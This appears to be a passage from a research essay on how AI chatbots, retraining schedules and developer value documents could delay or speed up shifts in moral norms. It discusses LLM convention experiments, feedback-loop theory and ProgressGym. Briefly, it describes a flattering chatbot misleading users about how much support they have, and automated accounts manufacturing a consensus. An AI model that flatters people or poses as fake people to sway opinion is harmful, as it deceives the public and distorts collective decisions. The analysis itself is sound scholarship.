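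The participants were students playing for about $36 each, and none of them risked losing a friend or a job by choosing green. But the experiment isolates a problem that would exist even in a well-informed society, where people know a norm is outdated but still can't agree on when to drop it.

### Tipping points among language models

Groups of AI systems can form and abandon conventions too. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapted the naming experiment for copies of a language model. Two copies at a time each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw a record of its last few interactions, and the instructions did not mention a wider group. In groups of 24 with ten letters to choose from, three of the four models tested settled on a single letter within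 about 15 rounds, and the fourth took longer.

Some letters won far more often than others, even when a copy with no history showed no preference among them. With only Q and M available, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 56.3% in their third. A copy that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped it chose Q only 45% of the time. Interaction amplified this asymmetry until the whole group preferred M. A developer who tested one copy without a history would have missed the bias.

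The researchers next added committed copies, which always used the losing letter. In a group of 48 copies of Llama 3, one committed copy (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker convention. With Llama 2, overturning a convention could take 67% of the group. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the weaker convention with no committed copies.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the models may be repeating what they learned from published research. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled. Most recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat it. If they are right, convergence is weak evidence that language models organise themselves as people do.

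Flint Ashery and colleagues responded to the data leakage criticism in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When they asked models about the game, every answer assumed a single partner. If each pair repeated its first successful choice, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. A model following the textbook would also stay with an established letter, but these groups switched under pressure from a minority.

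The reply is more convincing about tipping than about convergence. Knowing that repeating a successful move is rewarded could well help a group agree, but it doesn't explain why one model gives way to a single dissenter while another holds out against a majority. The critical shares still aren't directly comparable with the 25% for people. The models remembered three to five interactions, while people in Centola and colleagues' experiment behaved as if they remembered nine to thirteen, and shorter memories should make a convention easier to overturn. The letters also had no moral content, and the researchers left mixed groups of people and AI to future work.

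### How AI could delay or trigger a cascade

AI could affect human norms through at least four channels. For each, the table separates what experiments have shown from what remains conjecture.

| Channel | How it could delay a cascade | How it could trigger one | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conversation with a chatbot | People voice dissent where nobody else hears it | The chatbot tells people that others share their view | Shown when researchers give people the facts; conjectured for chatbots |
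| Automated accounts | Fake conformists make dissent look rare | Fake dissenters make it look common | Triggering shown with planted people in small groups; conjectured for AI accounts |
| Training on public statements | The model presents an outdated public consensus as what people think | A retrained model exaggerates support for a new norm | Conjectured |
| One model advising many people | Everyone hears that the norm still holds | Everyone hears that it is failing | Triggering shown for shared information in a laboratory; conjectured for chatbots |

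Someone may tell a chatbot what she wouldn't tell her neighbours. In Kuran's model, the discomfort of pretending eventually drives people to speak out. A sympathetic chatbot might relieve some of that discomfort and so raise her threshold for dissenting in public. It might instead help her write an open letter, or tell her about a survey in which most people agreed with her. The Saudi study shows how much such information can matter if it is accurate. But a flattering chatbot could let dissenters and defenders of the norm each believe they have more support than they do.

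Automated accounts change what other people appear to be doing. In Granovetter's second crowd, the riot stops at one person. If a fake rioter is added, the two people with threshold 2 see two rioters and join, and the riot spreads to everyone. The fake rioter can disappear once those two have joined, because three real rioters are enough to keep the riot spreading.

A fake person can also stop a riot. Suppose the thresholds in the first crowd are percentages, and the crowd gains one fake bystander who never joins. After the first window breaks, 1 person in 101 is rioting. This is just under 1%, so the person with a threshold of 1% stays out and the riot ends.

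Real societies are unlikely to be so finely balanced. In Granovetter's simulations, the first crowd's riot usually shrank to one person if friends influenced one another more than strangers did. The second crowd was much more stable and rarely produced more than five to ten rioters. An operator would probably need many accounts. Making up 25% of a forum with 1,000 genuine members, for example, would take about 333. Paying that many people to post is expensive, but software could run the accounts cheaply without ever changing their position, which matters because a committed minority's influence depends on its persistence.

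Governments already use people in this way. Centola and colleagues cite research on China's "50 Cent Party", whose members pose as ordinary users on social media to celebrate national pride and distract from grievances. Such posts would tend to delay a cascade. No one has tested whether AI accounts could change a moral norm among people. Users can ignore a stranger online more easily than participants could ignore a paid partner. If users suspect that many dissenters are fake, they may dismiss the real ones too.

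Training data can give a model a false picture of public opinion even if nobody has manipulated the data. Suppose that 60% of a country privately thinks factory farming is wrong but only 5% says so in public. A model trained on public statements would underestimate the opposition, and might give users a figure of about 5%, while an anonymous survey would find 60%. If the tipping point were 20%, as in Kuran's second case, the norm would survive if people believed the model's figure but could collapse if they believed the survey's.

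After a cascade, the error could reverse. People who still privately approved of factory farms would keep quiet, and the next model would wrongly learn that almost nobody approved. Unspoken views are even harder to recover from old texts, because their writers can't answer a survey. It is unclear how large the error is today. Training text also includes survey results and anonymous posts, in which people can be more candid, and the people who rate a model's answers may be more honest in private than in public.

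A single popular model could also make many communities change together. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. About 37% of these crowds would contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% would contain one starter but nobody willing to be second. Roughly half the crowds would therefore stay quiet, so two towns with the same attitudes could behave quite differently. If everyone relied on the same model's estimate of public opinion, this variety might disappear, and a norm could either fall almost everywhere at once or survive almost everywhere.

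The poll in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment shows that shared information can help people coordinate a change in norms. But a chatbot's answer is private, so a user doesn't know what her neighbours have heard. Unless people know that most others consult the same model and get the same answer, a chatbot may help them coordinate less than a newspaper headline would.

The effect also depends on whether the model reports what people do or what they want. Accurately reporting that 95% of people still follow a norm would discourage anyone thinking of breaking it, as faster news did in the experiment. But if it is also true that 60% would like to be rid of the norm, reporting that might encourage them. A developer can't make a chatbot neutral here just by making it truthful, because the choice of figure can affect whether the norm survives.

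### Released views and manufactured consensus

The speed of a cascade doesn't show whether people wanted the change. In both Andreoni and colleagues' and Centola and colleagues' experiments, change was rapid once enough people had switched. In the first, members already preferred green, and a successful cascade let them act on that preference. In the second, people outside the committed minority had no reason to prefer the new name except that others were using it, so the consensus was one the minority had created.

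A single cascade can reveal one group's private views and lead another group to hide theirs. When Kuran's second society passes its tipping point of 20%, everyone ends up supporting the opposition in public, including people who privately prefer the old order. Kuran suggests that revolutionary governments turn to repression and indoctrination partly because their leaders remember how quickly their predecessors lost support. Supporters of a new moral norm could entrench it in a similar way, by punishing doubt because they know how easily the old norm fell.

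A manufactured cascade is moral drift, because people follow a majority that did not exist when they changed their minds. Exposing the fake accounts afterwards may not reverse it, since by then the majority is real and people are penalized for dissenting. A cascade that releases a view people already held is not drift if they came to reject the old norm for reasons they would endorse on reflection, because it only makes an existing change visible. But they may have acquired the hidden view from a slanted chatbot, in which case the drift happened earlier and in private.

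Telling these cases apart requires a record of private opinion from before the cascade. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a column on their experiment, Andreoni and colleagues note that it is hard to know whether norms reflect what a society thinks at any given time. Regular anonymous surveys would help, but publishing the results could set off a cascade. In the laboratory, a single poll raised the number of societies that abandoned the old norm from zero to five out of six.

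## Does retraining models more often prevent stagnation or speed up drift?

Retraining models more often both reduces stagnation and speeds up drift. A model trained on recent data slows moral change less, because its values are closer to those people now have. But if the model is biased in some direction, frequent retraining lets that bias shift people's values faster. The size of both effects depends on how strongly chatbots influence people over the years, which nobody has measured. Developers can also change a model's values without any new data, by rewriting the documents that describe how it should behave.

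### A simple model of lag

A small model with invented numbers, offered as an illustration and not as a published result, makes the trade-off clear. Suppose that a single number represents a society's average attitude on one question, such as how much weight to give animal suffering. Four quantities determine how that number changes:

- g is how far the society would move each year for reasons unrelated to AI.
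- L is the AI's lag in years.
- b is the AI's bias, the constant distance between its position and the one society held L years ago.
- a is the fraction of the gap between themselves and the AI that people close each year.

If society moves at a steady speed v, it has covered a distance of vL since the time the AI's values reflect. The AI's position relative to present attitudes is therefore b − vL. People close a fraction a of that gap each year, so:

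v = g + a(b − vL)

Solving for v gives:

v = (g + ab) / (1 + aL)

Society approaches this speed from any starting point if a is between 0 and 1. The table shows the results when people close a fifth of the gap each year (a = 0.2).

| Case | Speed with a lag of 1 year | Speed with a lag of 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Society changes by itself, AI has no bias (g = 1, b = 0) | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Society would stand still, AI is biased (g = 0, b = 1) | 0.17 | 0.10 |
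| Both (g = 1, b = 1) | 1.00 | 0.60 |

In the first case, society would move at a speed of 1 without AI. The AI slows it down because it always represents attitudes people are leaving behind. In the second case, all the movement comes from the AI. People move towards its biased position, the next model learns from their new attitudes and adds the same bias, and so on.

Cutting the lag from five years to one makes society move two-thirds faster in every row. The formula divides both g, the movement from society's own reasons, and ab, the movement from the AI's bias, by 1 + aL, so changing the lag doesn't change the share that comes from each. A developer who wants less drift without more stagnation has to reduce the bias, b.

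The third row also shows that AI speeds up change overall only if b is greater than gL, the distance society would have covered by itself during the lag. With a lag of one year, a bias of 1 exactly cancels the braking effect.

Lag has a similar effect on sudden changes. If a scandal or a scientific discovery makes attitudes jump, the AI keeps pulling people towards their earlier views until it is trained on data that reflect the new ones. The share of the jump that lasts is 1/(1 + aL), or 83% with a one-year lag and 50% with a five-year lag. A five-year lag therefore halves the lasting change in attitudes, whether the jump came from a moral panic or a genuine insight.

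If developers never retrained the AI, its position would stay fixed and its pull would grow as people moved away. With g = 1 and a = 0.2, people would stop five units beyond the AI's position. This is stagnation, but it isn't quite value lock-in, because stronger reasons for change would still move people. If g doubled, they would stop ten units beyond the AI.

All of these results depend on a, the fraction of the gap that people close each year. If a were only 1%, a five-year lag would slow society by about 5%, and a bias of 1 would move it by about 0.01 a year. The persuasion experiments described earlier covered too few conversations to estimate a.

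The model also tracks only average opinion, leaving out minorities, tipping points and hidden opinions. In the model, the AI's pull grows in proportion to the gap, but people might ignore a chatbot whose views seem outdated. The bias is constant, whereas successive versions of a real chatbot may have different biases that partly cancel out. AI also has no effect on g, though a chatbot might help people find better arguments or flatter them until they stop looking for any.

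Nor does the formula say which movement is good. Some of g may be drift, and some of b may be a moral insight.

### When does repeated retraining settle down?

Computer scientists have a more general theory of models that change the data they later learn from. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The researchers asked what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the previous version helped produce. They call a model stable if retraining it on data it helped produce gives the same model.

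One of their examples concerns a biased coin, but it works equally well for opinions. Suppose that, without AI, 70% of city dwellers and 30% of country dwellers approve of some practice. A model predicts each group's approval, and people hear the predictions. This moves each group's approval from its original level further away from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. The first model predicts 70% for the city, which raises approval there to 74%. The second model predicts 74%, which raises it to 74.8%. After a few more rounds, approval settles at 75% in the city and 25% in the country.

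At that point, a developer who compared the model's predictions with a survey would find no error, even though the model has widened the difference between the groups from 40 percentage points to 50. Accuracy on fresh data is therefore poor evidence that a model reflects people's views without changing them.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles on a single stable model if:

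ε < γ/β

Here ε (sensitivity) is the most the data can change per unit of change in the model. γ (strong convexity) describes how sharply the training penalty rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β (smoothness) limits how abruptly the slope of that penalty can change. Loosely, the condition requires any change in one model to cause a smaller change in the next. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, the distance at least halves each time, and less than 0.1% of it remains after ten retrainings.

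Each step in the theorem is one retraining, however much time passes between them. If people react fully to each version before the next one arrives, retraining twice as often halves the time it takes to reach the stable point but doesn't move that point. More frequent retraining would therefore not have kept the city's approval at 70%.

Retraining can also go on forever without settling. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so successive models alternate between 1 and 0. Something similar could happen with moral opinion if people reacted against whatever a chatbot presented as the majority view. Supporters of a ban might relax on hearing that they were in the majority, while opponents organised, and the next model's answers would then show a majority against the ban. In that case, retraining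 more often would make the swings more frequent.

A norm close to its tipping point could break the condition too, because a small change in a model's output might cause a large change in people's behavior. Perdomo and colleagues showed that dropping any one of their assumptions can prevent retraining from settling, and a later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeats this point.

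Large language models generally don't meet these assumptions, because a neural network's training loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. But it deals with classifiers, which are much simpler than a chatbot that discusses ethics with millions of people. We can use the theory to reason about the feedback loop, but not to predict whether the loop around ChatGPT will stabilize.

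Settling isn't necessarily a good sign, either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which repeated retraining converges to the only stable model, even though that model has the highest prediction error of any available once its influence on people is taken into account. The model with the lowest such error can be just as troubling. In the city and country example, it would predict about 83% approval in the city. This overstates actual approval but also raises it to about 77%, and people are easier to predict when more of them agree. The theory doesn't measure whether people have good reasons for their opinions.

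### Do people return to their earlier views?

In the theory of performative prediction, a biased model can shift opinion only by a limited amount, whereas in the lag model a constant bias moves people indefinitely. The results differ because Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever a developer releases it. If the developer withdrew the model in the city example, approval would return to 70%. In the lag model, people keep their new attitudes, so each change starts where the last one ended.

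The truth is probably somewhere in between, since most of the persuasion Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within ten months. We can add this fading to the lag model by supposing that people return a fraction d of the way to their original view each year. If nothing else moves attitudes, the bias then shifts them by ab/d in total. With a = 0.2, b = 1 and d = 0.1, attitudes move two units and stop. The lag affects how long this shift takes but not its size.

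This is reassuring only while people have an original view to return to. Someone who grew up after the shift may never have held the earlier attitude, and the shifted one is normal to her. Persuasion that mostly fades in adults could still lead to lasting drift across generations, but a ten-month experiment can't detect this.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining settles in a wider range of cases, and can settle faster, if the developer combines data from earlier rounds with the latest data. Discarding old data to keep a model current could therefore make the loop less stable. But the paper's framework has no equivalent of g, and in a society that is changing for good reasons, old data would also hold the model back.

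### How language models age

Researchers have long known that language models become less accurate as the world changes. They use the term "temporal misalignment" for the mismatch between when the training text was written and when the model is used. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Lazaridou and colleagues, which found that models do worse on text written after their training period and that making them larger does not solve the problem by itself.

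*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) tested models on eight tasks in four areas of language. Performance declined faster over time on some tasks than on others, even within the same area. Further training on unlabelled text from the target year recovered only part of the lost performance, according to Kocur's summary, so fresh text does not automatically update everything a model has learned.

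A developer can update a model's pretraining text without updating its fine-tuning examples, or the other way round. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) repeated the fine-tuning experiments of Luu and colleagues, with similar results, and separately measured the effect of old pretraining text. Bhatia and colleagues found that a model's stances form largely in early fine-tuning, so a chatbot could be trained on last month's news and still get its moral stances from examples written years ago.

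*Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports that performance falls roughly linearly as the number of years between the training text and the test text grows. Models trained on a single month of news predicted text from that month best, but they also did relatively well on the same month in other years. Moral attitudes are unlikely to follow a yearly cycle, so these tests at least partly measure changes in topics and vocabulary.

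None of this work measured moral attitudes directly. A model's vocabulary can become outdated within months as new products and politicians appear, while its views on punishment may stay representative for decades. Where opinion is changing quickly, its views could become outdated before its vocabulary does. To find out how far a model's moral views lag behind public opinion, a developer would have to compare its answers with surveys from different years. A yearly series of models would make this easier. Kocur describes one, ChronoGPT, with versions from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available at the time.

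### Why a model's values are older than its cutoff

A model can be less up to date than its developer's announced cutoff suggests. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the reported cutoff from the effective cutoff, which is how recent the model's knowledge of a particular source is. In the paper's example, someone asks for tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022. The two dates differed drastically for many models, particularly newer ones.

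The paper traces the difference to two causes. First, developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web, and a copy made in 2023 contains many pages written long before. Second, developers try to remove duplicates but can miss slightly different copies of an old article, in which case the model trains on the old version many times and the latest version perhaps once.

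*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates models' knowledge cutoffs by asking about dated events and finding where the answers get worse. xAI's Grok-4 answered well about events from the start of 2021 until late 2024. For later events, its accuracy dropped and it began refusing to answer. Grok-4's own knowledge was about a year out of date when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. A web search can give a chatbot newer facts, but it doesn't retrain the attitudes that shape how the chatbot interprets them.

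Even an accurate cutoff understates the lag in values. A model can learn who won an election from a few recent articles, but its attitude to punishment or animals reflects the whole body of text it was trained on, most of which is older than the cutoff. For a model whose developer does nothing else to shape its values, the lag is roughly:

L = average age of the text at the cutoff + delay before release + half the time until replacement

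Suppose the training text is five years old on average at the cutoff, the developer releases the model six months later, and a new model replaces it after a year. The lag then averages six years. If the developer released a model with fresh data every two months, the lag would fall only to about five years and seven months. With g = 1, a = 0.2 and no bias, society's speed would rise from 0.45 to 0.47. If the developer kept the yearly schedule but weighted recent text more heavily, so that the average age of the training text fell to two years, the speed would rise to 0.63.

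On these numbers, the weight the developer gives to recent text matters far more than how often it retrains. Giving recent text more weight shortens the lag, but it also adds more AI-influenced text to the feedback loop, because recent text is the most likely to come from chatbots or from people who have used them.

### How often do developers replace their models?

Developers now release models quickly. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI introduced a new version number about every two months, counting versions 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 and 6.1. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's announcements, lists GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October.

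A new version number doesn't necessarily mean new training text. The 2026 entries in OpenAI's notes describe changes in ability, tone and availability but give no data cutoffs, so readers can't work out the lag from them. Some updates need no training. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In the lag model, such updates can change b without changing L.

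This is one reason the drops in variety that Qiu and colleagues linked to new versions of ChatGPT are hard to interpret. Users may also not all get the same update. According to Releasebot, on 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on free and low-cost plans but left the main GPT-6 model unchanged on two of its paid plans.

Old models can stay in use for years after better ones appear. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October 2026 but kept it available through its API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists models that the company planned to shut down in 2026, including a November 2023 preview of GPT-4 that was due to close in October, almost three years after its release. The lag that matters for society is an average across all the models people use, weighted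 by use, and the newest release may account for only part of that use.

### Values that developers write down

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave and use them to shape training. This lets them change a model's values however old its training data is. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document for its Claude models, that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses the constitution to write training examples. One document can therefore be turned into a large amount of new text that all reflects the same principles.

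Anthropic has rarely replaced Claude's constitution. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) dates the original to May 2023 and the new one to 21 January 2026, 32 months later. Anthropic rewrote it partly because Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) describes the change as a move away from training Claude to follow a simple list of principles.

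OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company published a first draft on 8 May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024) and has revised it much more often than Anthropic has revised its constitution. The table lists the five revisions from September 2025 to October 2026.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Principles for AI agents that act in the world; clearer ranking of conflicting instructions |
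| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; a section on supporting users' ties to other people |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | More guidance on relationships with teenagers; how to handle false premises |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; removal of most detailed style guidance |

These revisions came about six weeks to eight months apart. Most of the changes concern safety, honesty and how to treat users, rather than moral controversies such as abortion or animal farming. An earlier update, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, encourages models to answer politically and culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda.

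The five values in the October 2026 revision are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's view, the document already contained these principles and the new structure explains why the model should behave as it does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and also found them similar in philosophy. But he noticed that "love humanity" and "be curious" no longer have their own sections, though some of their content remains. He objects to OpenAI treating them as matters of style. Whether or not he is right, OpenAI changed the stated ideals of a very widely used chatbot by editing a document, without needing any change in public opinion.

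Rewriting the Model Spec doesn't change the model immediately. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, and that training may lag behind. Training can also accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. CNA reports in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that, when the October revision came out, OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect it. To track such gaps, OpenAI has published a set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

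A written rule can keep a model's values fixed even if the developer retrains the model every month. Suppose a rule required a chatbot to defend today's view of animal farming. The chatbot would keep defending that view however recent its training data were, and its pull towards that view would grow as people's attitudes moved away, just as with a model that nobody retrains. General principles carry less of this risk because people can reinterpret them. A chatbot told to minimise harm could give more weight to animals as evidence about their suffering accumulated, provided its developer counted that suffering as harm.

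Frequent revision avoids this kind of stagnation but adds another path to the feedback loop. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. Consulting the public gives people outside the company a say in these values. But if respondents already got some of their views from chatbots, a survey will double-count those views, much as preference data do.

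A developer could separate the effects of the value document and the training text by training four versions of a model, one for each combination of older or newer text and an older or newer document. If the versions' answers to moral questions differed mainly according to the document, retraining on newer text would do little to keep the model's values current. Both stagnation and drift would then depend more on the people who write the document than on how often the model is retrained.

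## How would an AI system learn moral progress from centuries of text?

Progress alignment is the proposal that AI systems learn the pattern in how human morality has changed over time and act on it, instead of copying today's values. Qiu and colleagues introduced it in *ProgressGym* (2024), a collection of historical language models, tests and training methods. Each historical model is trained on text from one past period to stand in for people of that time. An AI system can question a 13th-century model, then a 14th-century one, and so on up to the 21st, and look for a pattern in how the answers change. In the experiments so far, copying each century's answers has worked about as well as forecasting later ones, but the historical models may be too similar to each other for either result to be very informative.

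Frequent retraining can't replace this kind of learning, because a chatbot that perfectly followed public opinion would still share the public's moral blind spots. Qiu and colleagues therefore want AI systems to anticipate moral improvements as well as keep up with them. ProgressGym tests whether a system could find a past trend and use it, but leaves open whether such a trend can justify a future target.

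### A model for each century

The researchers started with the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Llama 3, a family of language models that Meta makes freely available. They continued pretraining each version separately on text from each century, using a mostly English collection that runs from 1221 to 2022. This produced 18 models, two for each of the nine centuries.

A model at this stage can continue a passage but doesn't reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning teaches it to answer, but the examples also carry values, as Bhatia and colleagues found. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 select about 3,000 examples that contained no opinions and could have come from any time in the past thousand years.

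Two sample answers from the larger models to a question about the relation between God and the King illustrate the result. The 13th-century model's answer is that God is the ultimate ruler and the King must uphold God's laws. The 21st-century model's answer is that the relation depends on culture and religion. The answers differ in the expected direction, but the 13th-century one also includes the remark that people in many monarchies regard the King as God's appointee, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than someone living under a medieval king.

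Llama 3 had already learned from a vast amount of modern text, and further training on old books doesn't erase what a network learned before. Training a model from scratch on old text would avoid this problem, but there is probably too little text from the early centuries to produce a fluent model.

### Nineteen numbers for a moral outlook

Nobody can read a model's values directly from its parameters, so the researchers gave each model a questionnaire. They took 1,868 questions from a set of moral dilemmas written for language models, a psychological survey of moral foundations, and a survey of worldviews. They then reworded these and generated similar ones, bringing the total to 5,104.

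The answers yield a list of 19 numbers, called a value vector. Ten concern moral rules, such as not deceiving people. Five cover the moral foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and four measure traditional, modern, postmodern and "integrated" worldviews. For example, the researchers ask the model in several wordings whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself, and average the probability that it agrees. A high average raises the model's number for loyalty.

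Two models are compared by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. This measure ignores overall strength, and it can be high even for quite different vectors when all the numbers are positive, as probabilities are. For example, if one society scores 0.8 on care and 0.4 on authority, and another scores the reverse, their cosine similarity is still 0.8 even though their priorities are opposite.

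The questions also measure some kinds of moral change better than others. Abolition may have depended more on people extending fairness to more people than on their caring more about fairness. A slaveholder and an abolitionist could both say that fairness matters a great deal, and the fairness score would then barely reflect their disagreement. Some questions are plainly modern, although the researchers tried to remove any that required knowledge of a particular time. One concerns a university student who has missed a graded assignment, and another offers "the mechanical universe driven by chance" as a possible answer.

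### Moral change in rounds of a hundred years

Qiu and colleagues describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to represent repeated decisions by someone who can't see the whole situation. Here, the AI system can't directly see what people value. In each round, it asks questions and gets answers that are incomplete evidence of those values. The system then updates itself, people's values change, and the next round begins. A formula scores the whole sequence. "Markov" means that the next state of people's values depends only on their present state and on what the AI does.

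Each round represents a century. In all three tasks, the historical models stand in for the people, and another language model serves as the AI system that learns from them.

| Task | How people's values change | What the score compares | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | As in the historical models, whatever the AI does | The AI with the current century | 8 |
| Predict | As in the historical models, whatever the AI does | The AI with all centuries, giving later ones more weight | 45 |
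| Coevolve | Through both history and the AI's influence | The influenced people with all centuries, giving later ones more weight | 45 |

The follow score simply adds up the cosine similarities, so a perfect match in all eight scored rounds would earn 8 points.

Scoring the predict task is more complicated. Suppose there were only three centuries and a model's similarities to them, from earliest to latest, were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Its score for the round would be the sum of its best match among all three (0.9), its best match among the last two (0.8) and its match with the last (0.8), or 2.5. A model with similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would score 2.7, because its best match is with the latest century and so counts all three times.

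By this rule, a model that jumped straight to 21st-century values in the first round would get full marks for that round. The score therefore rewards resemblance to the latest century more than an accurate forecast of the next one. (The printed formula would allow 72 points over eight rounds and nine centuries, so the program behind the stated maximum of 45 probably makes fewer comparisons.)

In the coevolve task, the AI can also influence the simulated people. According to the paper's pseudocode, each round has four steps:

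1. The AI system learns from the answers of the current century's historical model.
2. The simulated people learn from the next century's historical model, which represents the moral change that actually took place.
3. The simulated people then learn from the AI system's answers.
4. The program compares the simulated people with every century's model and adds to the score.

"Learning" in the second and third steps means ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers chose the simplest simulation they could, which does not model arguments, minorities or tipping points.

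### Copying values or forecasting them

One way an AI system learns from preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The AI system then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly to rank the preferred answer above the rejected one, relative to a reference model, according to AgileRL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*. It needs no reward model, and is simpler and usually more stable than methods that use one. In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open tools when DPO appeared in May 2023.

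In ProgressGym, the historical model chooses between two possible answers to each question, and its choices serve as the preference data. Lifelong algorithms apply RLHF or DPO to each century's choices in turn, without making any forecast. The iterative version continues from the model it produced for the previous century, while the independent version starts from the original model each time.

Extrapolative algorithms forecast the choices of a later century and train the model on those instead. They also come in iterative and independent versions. Only the training data change, so a developer can use them with RLHF, DPO or any other procedure that learns from preferences.

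### One question over three centuries

Suppose we ask the historical model whether the law should protect animals, and record +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Over three centuries, its answers are −1, −1 and +1.

A straight-line forecast repeats the latest change. The answer has just risen by 2, so the forecast is 3 for the next century and 5 for the one after.

A quadratic forecast also takes into account that the change itself has grown. The answer rose by 0 in the first interval and by 2 in the second. If the rise keeps growing by 2, the next rises are 4 and 6, so the forecast is 5 one century ahead and 11 two centuries ahead. If the last three answers are a, b and c, the general formulas are:

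one century ahead = 3c − 3b + a

two centuries ahead = 6c − 8b + 3a

The program treats the size of a forecast as the strength of the preference, because a number like 11 can't be a literal answer to a yes-or-no question. A forecast of 5 adds five copies of the "yes" preference to the training data. The program adds at most five copies, so a forecast of 11 has the same effect.

The same arithmetic gives the forecasts for other patterns. Reversing all the signs in a row covers the remaining cases.

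| Last three answers | Straight line, one and two centuries ahead | Quadratic, one and two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 | 3, 5 | 5, 11 |
| −1, +1, +1 | 1, 1 | −1, −5 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 3, 5 | 7, 17 |
| +1, +1, +1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The second row is alarming because the quadratic method forecasts that a society will reverse a reform it has kept for a century. The method treats the pause after the reform as a slowdown and extrapolates it into a reversal. If +1 meant "slavery is wrong", an AI system trained on the two-century forecast would get five votes for the opposite view.

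The quadratic method produces its strongest forecast in the third row, where the answer changes and then changes back, perhaps for no good reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* raises a similar difficulty for systems that learn from individuals, whose moral judgments can be unstable over time. Forecasting makes this instability more serious, because changing one middle answer from +1 to −1 raises the two-century forecast from 1 to 17. The cap of five limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

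Reducing every answer to +1 or −1 also discards useful information. The program records a complete reversal when the probability that a historical model chooses "yes" rises from 49% to 51%, but no change when it rises from 51% to 99%.

The paper is inconsistent about which forecast its "second-order" method makes. The equation in the main text requires the second differences of the forecasts to be zero, which gives a straight line. Theorem 1 in the appendix instead fits a quadratic. The proof appears to be off by one, since the second differences of a quadratic are constant and only the third differences are zero.

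In a footnote consistent with the theorem, Qiu and colleagues equate lifelong algorithms with order-zero extrapolation. This makes sense if order zero means repeating the latest answer, but under the main text's equation, every order-zero forecast would be zero. The appendix cites the lines of the released program that do the calculation (65 to 82), and checking them would show which version produced the published scores.

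For the second-order method that the researchers tested, which looks two centuries ahead, the cap makes the straight line and the quadratic produce the same training data in every row of the table except the second. In that row, the straight line gives one vote for the reform and the quadratic gives five against it.

### Did forecasting beat following?

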